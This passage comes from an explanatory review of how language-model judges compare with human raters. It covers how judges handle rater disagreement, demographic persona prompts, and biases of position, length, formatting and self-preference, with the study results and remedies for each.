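A developer could therefore run several prompts or models and treat a split among them as a sign that people would split too. The split wouldn't show how many people are on each side, or why. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 judges on texts in Indian languages and found that they agreed with one another about as much as people did. On subjective criteria, however, their agreement with people reached only 58 to 66 percent of the human level. A panel of judges can thus disagree as much as people do, but about different things.

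Running one judge repeatedly seems a poor substitute for asking several people. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (Bakshi, Wang and Shahid, 2026) had ten volunteers choose between two charts of the same data, for 24 such pairs, and ran each of five models repeatedly on the same pairs. Four of the models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.5, were each more consistent across runs than the volunteers were with one another on 21 to 24 of the pairs. If a model's answers had followed the same split as the volunteers', ten runs would have looked more consistent than the volunteers on only about 11 pairs. The study is a small pilot, and it asked the models to choose a chart rather than predict how people would vote, so their consistency doesn't necessarily mean they fail to understand people.

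The fifth model, Phi-4 Multimodal, came much closer to matching how much the volunteers' verdicts varied. But in 57 percent of its responses it misidentified the type of chart or failed to name one. Its verdicts probably varied because it couldn't read the charts reliably, while the volunteers could read them but had different preferences. AlpacaFarm's coin flips also produced a realistic amount of variation without reproducing the reasons people disagree.

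### Asking for the split

A developer can instead ask a judge what share of people would give each verdict. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared this with asking for the most likely human label ten times and counting the answers. They used data on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. In 95 percent of their comparisons, the direct forecast was better at predicting which items would divide people. Repeated sampling was usually better at naming the majority label, so a judge that predicts the majority label well may predict disagreement poorly, or the reverse.

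Some kinds of reasoning training made the forecasts worse. On items where at least a third of raters disagreed with the majority, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat related chat models in only 18 percent of comparisons. Asking the chat models to work step by step usually helped, so reasoning itself wasn't the cause. Ni and colleagues read a sample of answers on which a reasoning model and a related chat model differed. The reasoning model's answers usually assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat model's answers took more account of raters' different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage that assumption, though the sample had only 40 items.

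None of the models predicted people's preferences between chatbot responses well. On the divided items, even the best model was off by an average of 18 percentage points. The minority's share on these items was always between a third and a half, so a constant guess of 50 percent would never have been off by more than 17 points. A small model fine-tuned on human labels had an error of only 9 points, but it may have learned little more than to guess near the middle. On a random sample of pairs, its predictions of disagreement had almost no correlation (0.003) with actual disagreement.

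Disagreement about hate speech was easier to predict than disagreement about chatbot answers. The best fine-tuned model's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with actual disagreement, and the best prompted model's had a correlation of 0.46. The contrast suggests that disagreement about chatbot answers is especially hard to predict from the text alone, though the prompted models are from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

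### When more than one rating is reasonable

A 60–40 split can occur even when all the raters hold the same view. All 100 raters of the wedding toasts might have thought both drafts equally good and picked one because the form required it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies a related problem, rating indeterminacy, which arises when a criterion has several valid interpretations, so that a rater could consider more than one rating reasonable. Most forms let the rater record only one.

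AlpacaFarm forced this choice on both people and models. The human raters could say that an answer was only "slightly better", but their instructions discouraged it, and the researchers later treated those labels like any others. ChatGPT sometimes replied that neither answer was better and that it depended on personal preference, even though its prompt told it to choose, so the researchers made words such as "Neither" and "Both" less likely in its output.

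Requiring raters to choose a single label can make a good judge score badly. Suppose a test set has 100 comments that are clearly offensive or clearly harmless, and 100 borderline ones for which people consider both labels reasonable. When forced to choose, most people call the borderline comments harmless. Judge X gets every clear case right but calls the borderline comments offensive, so it matches the majority on 50 percent of the set. Judge Y gets only 70 of the clear cases right but calls the borderline comments harmless, so it matches on 85 percent. If raters could mark every label they considered reasonable, X would score 100 percent and Y would stay at 85.

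The paper recommends collecting such sets of acceptable ratings. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges that researchers would choose by the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen with the sets. Collecting sets also leaves real disagreements in place, because a person who finds a comment plainly offensive will mark only that label. A website that must delete or keep each comment still needs a rule for borderline cases, which X and Y would treat in opposite ways.

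### Judges prompted to speak for a group

If people disagree along social lines, a developer might ask a judge to answer for one group at a time. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a typical prompt, which tells the model to role-play a user of a certain gender, race, age and education and rate an assistant's answer. The developer hopes that enough profiles will recreate the range of opinion that a single rating leaves out.

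*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether models reproduce disagreement among people. It had 23 open-weight models rate how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were on a five-point scale, then compared the probabilities each model gave to the five ratings with the ratings from real members of each demographic group. Averages would have hidden the disagreement within each group. For example, four men rated the offensiveness of an angry Reddit comment about abortion laws 2, 2, 3 and 3, while four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5, so both groups averaged 2.5. When Llama 70B was told to answer as a woman, it put 84 percent of its probability on the lowest rating and almost none on the highest.

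Without a profile, the models were generally closest to White and college-educated raters. Adding a profile helped most base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. But developers normally use instruction-tuned models as judges, and for those the effect depended on the group. On average, profiles moved the judges closer to White raters and men, and further from women and Black and Asian raters. The largest loss for a single attribute was on offensiveness, where telling a judge to answer as a Black rater moved it about 0.3 points further from Black raters' actual ratings on the five-point scale.

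The judges seem to have applied stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' offensiveness ratings were 0.052 above the overall average, but adding their profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but their profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. The judges already rated the comments as too offensive, so raising the ratings made the match worse. Their politeness ratings started too low, so raising them improved the match, even for Asian raters, who gave lower politeness ratings than average. A better match after adding a profile therefore doesn't prove that the judge captured how that group differs from other raters.

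These effects are mostly small, and the tests cover three English tasks and no frontier models. Each text had only about six ratings, so the reference for any one group's view of a text is rough. Still, the results give little support for replacing raters from a minority group with a model given a sentence describing them.

A detailed description of one person may work better than a demographic label. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a judge used profiles of students to predict which answers they would prefer. The paper's two authors made the same predictions for 204 comparisons, and the judge disagreed with them about as much as they disagreed with each other. Its confidence was also higher when people found the choice clearer. But because the two authors were also guessing, their agreement with the judge shows only that it interpreted the profiles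 much as they did. A real student might have chosen differently.

### Whose judgment is lost

The effect of majority verdicts on individuals depends on whether the same people are repeatedly overruled. Suppose 100 people split 60–40 on each of 100 questions. If the minority is a different random 40 people each time, the majority verdict overrules each person on about 40 questions. If the minority is always the same 40 people, it overrules them on all 100 questions and never overrules the other 60. The judge's agreement score is 60 percent in both cases. The results of Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that the actual pattern is between these two, with Black raters and raters without a college degree overruled more often than others.

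Experts and crowdworkers can also disagree with each other. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where both crowdworkers agreed and both experts agreed, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. If 82 percent of all raters preferred the same answer, two unanimous pairs of raters would contradict each other about 9 percent of the time by chance, so that figure alone doesn't show that experts have different standards. But all three model judges that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, though the cause is unclear. A judge that matches crowdworkers well may not match experts as well, so a developer who wants expert judgment should check the judge against experts.

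These losses may not show up in rankings. Jha found that six chatbots ranked in the same order whether experts or crowdworkers supplied the labels. Similarly, AlpacaFarm ranked methods well even with a quarter of its training labels flipped. Errors in opposite directions cancel when researchers average over thousands of comparisons, but a reward model learns from the individual labels. Even in rankings, errors are less likely to cancel when models are closely matched. Jha estimates that with ten chatbots, changing the raters would alter the order 86 percent of the time.

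Researchers sometimes discard human judgments before comparing a model with people. Dubois and colleagues accepted only crowdworkers who agreed with their own labels more than 70 percent of the time on a qualifying test. They later found that one of these workers agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, so they ended the work and deleted that person's labels. Random clicking would produce the same figure, and carelessness is the most likely explanation. But a careful rater with unusual tastes could fail the same check, and removing that rater would make GPT-4 look like a better match for people than it is.

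## Effects of order, length and formatting

A model judge's verdict can depend on features unrelated to an answer's quality, such as its position, length or use of bullet points. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a judgment bias and distinguish it from a judgment error, in which the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to tell which answer is better. Accepting 7 as the square root of 36 is an error, whereas a judge shows bias if it knows that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 but prefers the opposite answer when that answer cites an impressive-sounding book. To separate the two, they add one such feature to existing pairs of answers and count only the pairs that the judge got right beforehand.

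A biased judge may still simulate people accurately. If human raters prefer longer answers, a judge that predicts their choices well will prefer them too. Measuring how much of a bias is specific to the judge requires comparing its choices with people's on the same pairs of answers, and few studies do this.

Order usually distorts a ranking less than length or formatting does. If developers randomize the order, a preference for the first answer helps every chatbot about equally often and mostly pulls win rates toward 50 percent. But a chatbot that always writes long answers with bullet points benefits in every comparison from a judge's preference for such answers.

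### Order

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. To test for it, researchers show the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls a change in the judge's preference after the swap a position flip.

The flip rate doesn't show which position the judge favors, or whether it favors one at all. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, never calls a tie, and flips on 20 of them. If it picks the first-shown answer both times on all 20, the first position wins 120 of the 200 verdicts, or 60 percent. If it does so on only 10 and picks the second-shown answer both times on the other 10, each position wins 100. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between the first-shown answer's win rate and one half. By that measure, the bias is 0.10 in the first case and 0 in the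 second, although the flip rate is 20 percent in both.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had one model compare pairs of statements for two political science studies. Swapping the order of the statements changed the model's choice on 8.8 percent of pairs in one study and 8.5 percent in the other. The model leaned slightly toward the second-listed statement in one study and had almost no lean in the other. Position bias may therefore depend on the question as well as the model.

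Norman and colleagues cite older studies that found flip rates of 25 to 50 percent. In their own tests, 17 judges averaged 9.9 percent on MT-Bench and 17.3 percent on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The table shows seven of these judges. Test-retest reliability measures how well a judge's verdicts match when it sees the same pairs again, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
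|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Across 21 judges, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest bias but were also the two most repeatable judges on MT-Bench. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so a developer who checks only repeatability could choose a badly biased judge.

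The largest bias figures need some caution, though. Without ties, the bias can never exceed half the flip rate (0.10 for the 20 percent flip rate in the example above). Nine of the 17 judges exceed this limit, and Qwen's bias is slightly higher than its whole flip rate. Ties may be the reason. If a judge with no position preference declares a tie on 20 percent of pairs, the first-shown answer wins only 40 percent of the time, which looks like a bias of 0.10. The flip rates are easier to interpret, and they support the same warning about repeatability. On JudgeBench, Qwen had a test-retest reliability of 0.979 but changed its verdict on more than a third of the pairs when the order changed.

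Order matters most when the judge finds the answers close in quality, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes. An extension of the Bradley–Terry formula shows why. According to *DIAL* (2026), statisticians had worked out how to include order effects in the formula by 1977. In its simplest form, the extension adds a constant δ for appearing first:

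P(first-shown answer wins) = σ(r(first) − r(second) + δ)

If δ is 0.4, the first of two equally good answers wins 60 percent of the time instead of 50. If the first answer is 3 points better, the same δ raises its chance of winning only from 95 to 97 percent.

This probably explains why Llama 3.3 70B flipped three times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often. Llama often couldn't tell which answer was correct, so order had more influence. The other two picked the correct answer about 96 percent of the time, so few pairs were close for them.

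*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) instead tested judges with the same answer in both positions. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the first position minus the share for the second, so a 60–40 split scores 0.20, compared with 0.10 on Norman and colleagues' scale. None of the five judges, all models from 2024 or 2025, scored above 0.04, and Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible.

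That conclusion is too broad, because the judges could call a tie, which is easy when the two answers are identical. The test shows that the judges don't automatically prefer one position, but not how order affects a close choice between different answers. Soumik's MT-Bench results suggest that order does affect such choices. When the judges saw real pairs in both orders, with a tie recorded whenever the verdicts disagreed, the share of ties rose by 8 to 18 percentage points. Order, perhaps along with random variation between runs, must have changed at least that share of verdicts.

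Some judges are so sensitive to order that their individual verdicts mean little. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested a panel of four open models, and 55.4 percent of pairs had a different winner after the order of the answers was swapped. Choosing at random would produce 50 percent. Gemma had the highest rate, at 78.8 percent, about what a judge would produce if it ignored the answers' content and picked the first one 88 percent of the time. The rates for Llama and Qwen were 47.3 and 42.1 percent. Below 50 percent, the rate alone can't distinguish a mild position bias from random inconsistency.

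Neither Norman and colleagues nor Soumik showed people the answers in both orders, so their results don't establish whether judges are more sensitive to order than human raters. For most purposes, this missing comparison matters less than it would for length. If raters see the answers in random order, any preference they have for one position averages out, so there is no reason for a judge to reproduce it.

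### Length

Verbosity bias is harder to measure because longer answers are often better. An answer that covers three causes of a war may be better than one that covers a single cause, so a judge that picks the longer answer more often isn't necessarily biased.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts early studies that found GPT-4 tended to favor longer answers when quality was comparable. On very simple problems, GPT-4 judges even preferred long answers that were wrong. Lee and colleagues' correction for length showed that people also prefer longer answers.

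Norman and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias has become small under a standard pairwise prompt. For ordinary MT-Bench pairs, they correlated the difference in length between the two answers with the judge's verdict, and the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

Soumik tested length more directly, with 50 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash had padded a short answer without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the padded ones 178. An unbiased judge was expected to call each pair a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

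| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude's score means it chose the shorter answer on only six more pairs than the longer one, which could easily be chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be easily explained by chance. In a companion test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 percent of their length, and all five judges chose the complete version at least 88 percent of the time. This suggests that all five could recognize an incomplete answer, although some also favored padded ones.

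Llama and both Gemini 2.5 models also had correlations near zero in Norman and colleagues' tests. Both results can be right, because even a slight preference for length can decide the verdict when padding is the only difference between two answers. Ordinary answers also differ in accuracy and relevance, which usually matter more. Some long answers are thorough and others are repetitive, like LLaMA-13B's answer about the Federal Reserve. A judge could reward padding but penalize repetition, and the two effects could cancel in a correlation.

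Still, the near-zero correlations are weak evidence that judges ignore length. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically produces correlations of around 0.01 to 0.02, so it is odd that all 21 are so close to zero. An unbiased judge should also show a positive correlation if longer MT-Bench answers are better on average. A mistake in how the analysis combined the two orders could explain both oddities, though this is only a guess. If the sign of the length difference didn't change when the answers were swapped, verdicts for the longer answer would cancel out. Norman and colleagues warn against extending the result to other prompts or tasks.

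In Soumik's test, no human rater compared the padded answers with the short ones, and some readers might prefer a fuller explanation even if it contains no new facts. The test therefore shows that judges differ in how strongly they favor elaboration, but not which one best matches human preferences.

### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a model judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Chatbots could raise their win rate by writing more, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version in 2024. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

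P(chatbot preferred) = σ(quality gap + φ × tanh(length gap / s) + instruction effect)

The quality gap is a constant for each chatbot. The length gap is how much longer the chatbot's answer is than the baseline's, and s is the typical size of that gap. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so being 5,000 words longer has hardly more effect than being 1,000 words longer. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length is associated with the judge's verdicts for that chatbot. The instruction effect accounts for some requests being harder for the chatbot than others.

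To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length gap to zero for every instruction and average the predicted probabilities. Suppose a chatbot has a quality gap of 0.2, its long answers add 0.6, and the instruction effect is zero. The judge prefers it 69 percent of the time, since σ(0.8) is about 0.69. Without the length term, its win rate falls to 55 percent.

The length correction can remove too much, because the regression doesn't separate padding from extra information. Research described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* attributes most of the advantage of longer answers to the additional information in them. The same researchers built AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval that compares a chatbot's answer with a reference answer of similar length. This avoids estimating the effect of length, but it doesn't reward a chatbot for choosing a suitable length.

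A correction for length can also make a judge less like people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, argue that if the goal is to match human preferences, corrections should be relative to those preferences. If people give a longer answer an advantage of 0.4 and the judge gives it 0.6, the judge is off by 0.2. Removing the judge's whole preference for length leaves it off by 0.4. For a single feature, their model is

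judge's score = β × human score + γ × length

where γ measures how far the judge's treatment of length differs from people's. When γ is zero, the judge needs no correction for length, even if it strongly prefers long answers. Estimating γ takes human labels, while length-controlled AlpacaEval needs only the judge's verdicts.

A developer who thinks people overvalue long answers may reasonably remove the whole length effect from a judge, but that judge then no longer simulates human raters.

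### Formatting

To measure style bias, Soumik gave the judges 50 pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so a preference for one position would cancel out. On the scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Style bias was larger than position or verbosity bias for every judge except Llama, whose preference for length was slightly stronger.

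People might prefer formatted answers too, so Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. One chose markdown 63 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, an average of 57 percent, and they agreed on 53 percent of the pairs. On the same pairs, four of the model judges chose markdown 73 to 97 percent of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53 percent of the time.

The judges could call a tie and the people never did, so their raw percentages are not directly comparable. Llama chose markdown on 73 percent of the pairs, the closest of the four judges to the human figure, but it chose prose on only 3 percent. Excluding ties, it preferred markdown about 96 percent of the time. GPT-4o's figure on the same basis is 57 percent, the same as the human average.

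Two people, one of whom designed the study, are a very small sample. Soumik's margin of error of 13 percentage points doesn't account for how much other readers might differ from these two. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro is large enough that a bigger study would probably still find one, but its size is uncertain and may depend on the subject. Claude always chose markdown for mathematical and factual questions but had no net preference on creative writing. A list may really make a technical answer easier to use, but 30 pairs are too few to compare people and judges by subject.

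The way researchers build a formatting test can affect its result. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measured style bias by adding a single bullet point to a correct answer, and the score depended on the answer's length. The test also used a fixed order, so a preference for a position could be mistaken for a preference for the bullet.

*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, starts from disagreements between judges and people instead of a list of suspected biases. The disagreements came from 1,830 cases in five public preference datasets, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. The researchers looked for features that might explain the disagreements. They then took cases where the judge and people agreed, changed one feature at a time, and checked whether the judge's verdict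 changed.

Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists had the largest effect, reversing 28.6 percent of verdicts on average. The average was 19.6 percent for a focus on implementation, 15.4 percent for a professional tone, and about 8 percent each for technical jargon and narrative structure. GPT-4o reversed 39.4 percent of its verdicts after the list rewrites and, in separate tests, 36.6 percent when the length changed.

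These figures may be compatible with Soumik's, in which GPT-4o was almost neutral about both markdown and length, because a reversal rate counts changes in either direction, while Soumik's score counts only the net preference. Some verdicts would probably change after any rewrite, and the 8 percent rates for jargon and narrative roughly indicate how many. The average for lists is well above that, so judges seem to respond to the list form or to something that comes with it, possibly a change in what the answer covers. People judged the original answers, though, and might also have changed their minds about some of the rewritten ones.

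*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* found that a language-model judge favored reasoning models' stories far more than people did. The judge also tended to give stories with shorter sentences higher scores on most measures. For engagement, the correlation between score and sentence length was −0.70 across 120 stories. Human preferences were related to fewer surface features than the judge's scores were. The correlation doesn't prove that short sentences raised the scores, because those stories may also have differed in other ways.

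### Which remedies work

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. Soumik compared this with a prompt that required step-by-step analysis, and with a combined method in which the judge analyzed the answers step by step and scored them on five criteria, in both orders. Whenever the two orders gave different verdicts, the result was a tie. The table shows agreement with the human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs and accuracy on about 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

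| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% / 74.0% | 58.8% / 70.0% | 65.2% / 87.0% | 69.5% / 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% / 80.0% | 68.2% / 78.5% | 65.5% / 83.0% | 71.0% / 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% / 83.5% | 66.7% / 76.0% | 66.2% / 83.5% | 65.5% / 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% / 73.4% | 66.5% / 62.3% | 65.4% / 76.4% | 65.7% / 65.3% |
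| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% / 66.5% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 66.0% / 70.5% | 69.5% / 53.5% |

On MT-Bench, the combined method raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama, and barely changed it for the other two judges. Flash's 71 percent agreement was the highest of any judge and method, at about a tenth of a cent per evaluation. Scoring on the five criteria alone changed agreement by at most about two points.

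Swapping the order lowered every judge's score on LLMBar, partly because Soumik counted a flipped verdict as a tie. Each LLMBar pair has one right answer, so when a judge flips, one of its two verdicts is right, and a single order would be right on half of these pairs on average. Counting the flips as ties makes the judge wrong on all of them, because LLMBar's labels contain no ties. Flips on 22 percent of pairs would therefore lower the score by about 11 points, which is how much GPT-4o lost. On MT-Bench, about a quarter of the human labels were ties, so the same rule sometimes turned a wrong verdict into a right one.

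A developer who needs to pick a winner could average the judge's probabilities over the two orders, as Lee and colleagues did, and use whatever preference remains. But when a judge chooses mostly by position, as Gemma did, the average is close to 50–50 even if one answer is better.

Most pairs don't need a second run in the opposite order. *Will the Judge Flip?* tested whether a simple classifier could use a judge's internal activations from one order to predict whether its verdict would flip in the other. For all four judges tested, the classifier predicted flips on new pairs better than a baseline that didn't use the activations. A developer with access to a model's internals could use such a classifier to decide which pairs to run again.

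A method can raise a judge's agreement with people without removing its biases. Claude gained most from the combined method, but its style bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its length score went from −0.12 to +0.14. Step-by-step analysis reduced style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it moved GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26. None of the methods reduced verbosity bias for every judge.

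Soumik recommends putting both answers into the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore the format. Using one format is more dependable because it removes differences in markdown that the judge could favor, but it would be wrong for a request that asks for a table. Where answers can't share a format, developers can estimate a feature's effect on the judge's preference and subtract it. *Auditing the Judge* does this with a regression that needs no retraining. According to EconoTimes, the method corrected about 31.8 percent of the verdict changes caused by bias.

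Developers can also try to reduce these biases by training their own judge. Zhou and colleagues add features such as length or confident wording to worse answers, then train the judge to keep rejecting those answers. They report that this reduced the biases while largely preserving the judge's general ability.

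## Whether judges favor their own outputs

Developers sometimes use the same model to write answers and to grade them, for instance when they compare their model with a competitor's or have it pick the best of its own drafts. The model may then show self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

A judge that often picks its own answers isn't necessarily favoring them, because a strong model's answers may be better. Suppose a judge compares its answers to 100 questions with a rival's and picks its own 70 times. If human raters also prefer the judge's answer on 70 of the questions, the total shows no favoritism. If they prefer it on only 60, the judge has given itself 10 extra wins.

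That difference can be smaller than the number of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose the judge picks its own answer on 54 of the 60 pairs where people prefer it, and on 16 of the 40 where people prefer the rival's. Its 10 extra wins are then 16 undeserved wins minus 6 deserved ones that it missed. Even the 16 may have little to do with authorship, because a judge that finds these 40 questions hard could accept a weak answer from any model. Researchers can check by replacing the judge's 40 losing answers with another model's losing answers. If the judge picks the replacements 14 times, only 2 of its 16 undeserved wins depend on its having written the answer.

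Research on self-preference has moved through roughly these measures, and the estimates have mostly shrunk along the way.

### Recognizing one's own text

Researchers who used GPT-4 as the judge in early benchmarks noticed that it seemed to favor its own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favor their own text because they recognize it. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one by the model being tested and one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary was better, and another asked which one the model had written. They ran each prompt with the summaries in both orders and averaged the model's probabilities.

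The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries, but they could compare the models with each other. If both models judge correctly and GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average probability of 60 percent, then GPT-3.5 should prefer its own with an average probability of 40 percent. For every pair of models, the two figures added up to more than 100 percent, so at least one model in each pair overrated its own summaries.

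GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5 percent of the time, while Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90 percent. The better a model recognized its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, showed the same relationship.

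Panickssery and colleagues describe this as initial evidence that recognition causes preference, but there is another possible explanation. The two prompts had almost the same form, and both required the answer "1" or "2". A model trained to give the number of its own summary may have kept doing so when asked about quality. Likewise, a model trained to pick the longer summary might have picked it in answer to both questions, which would put it on the same line.

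Order effects also make the results less certain. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference on 25 percent of pairs, GPT-3.5's on 58 percent and Llama 2's on 89 percent.

### How much of the preference is deserved

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers: math problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The judges that solved more problems also picked their own answers more often, and they were mostly right to do so. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own math answer and exactly one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct 97 percent of the time.

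But Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer 86 percent of the time on math problems that it had failed and the other model had solved. Both figures are possible because it failed so few of the problems. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs with one correct answer, the judge's own answer is correct in 960. If it picks its own answer in 940 of those pairs and in 34 of the other 40, then it is right 97 percent of the time when it picks its own answer, but it also picks its own answer in 85 percent of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

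No program can check open-ended answers, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the majority verdict of three other models as a reference. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3 percent of the time, while the reference judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time, so Qwen, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0 percent of the time, would have made Qwen look slightly biased toward itself. The reference is imperfect, however. On a sample of 100 pairs, the reference judges gave one model 66 wins and human annotators gave it 63, but the two groups agreed on only 74 of the pairs.

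Small models appeared much more biased than large ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B's win rate for itself was 41.7 percentage points above the reference, compared with 2.1 points for the 14B version. But random choice could produce the same pattern. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answer half the time, so if its answers should win only 8 percent of comparisons, it will appear to favor itself by 42 points.

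Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They reran four earlier experiments, including the three above, and looked at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one. They replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival, and measured how much probability the judge gave each answer. The table shows six of their results.

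| Judge and task | Probability given to its own losing answers | Difference from other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, open-ended requests | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

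The smallest Qwen model gave about 50 percent to every losing answer, whoever wrote it, so its apparent bias was just guessing. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference remained after the control. Results varied widely around this average. In 44 percent of the tests there was no excess or a negative one, while larger models and the Qwen family often kept a clear excess. Some individual figures are rough, such as Qwen2.5-72B's math result, which comes from only 20 failed problems.

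GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 assigned lower probability to their own losing news summaries than to other models', the opposite of what the 2024 study would suggest. But GPT-5 decided which summaries lost, and people might have decided differently.

Roytburg and colleagues found similar but less precise results when they used only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. This restriction addresses the possible objection that replacement answers may be wrong in more obvious ways. For example, a judge that calculates 7 × 8 as 54 will accept 54 from any model but may reject 63.

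### Pairs of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that were about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Three experts separately grouped answers by quality, and their groups matched this classification 79.8 percent of the time on a deliberately difficult set of pairs.

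Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The researchers counted a vote for itself only if it picked its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline from pairs written by two other models, in which they designated one answer as the target and counted how often the judge picked it both times:

self-preference = rate for its own answer − rate for the target answer

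Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three had self-preference scores close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer on 74.1 percent of pairs and the target on 43.4 percent, for a score of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer on 19.3 percent and the target on 42.2 percent, for a score of −22.9 points.

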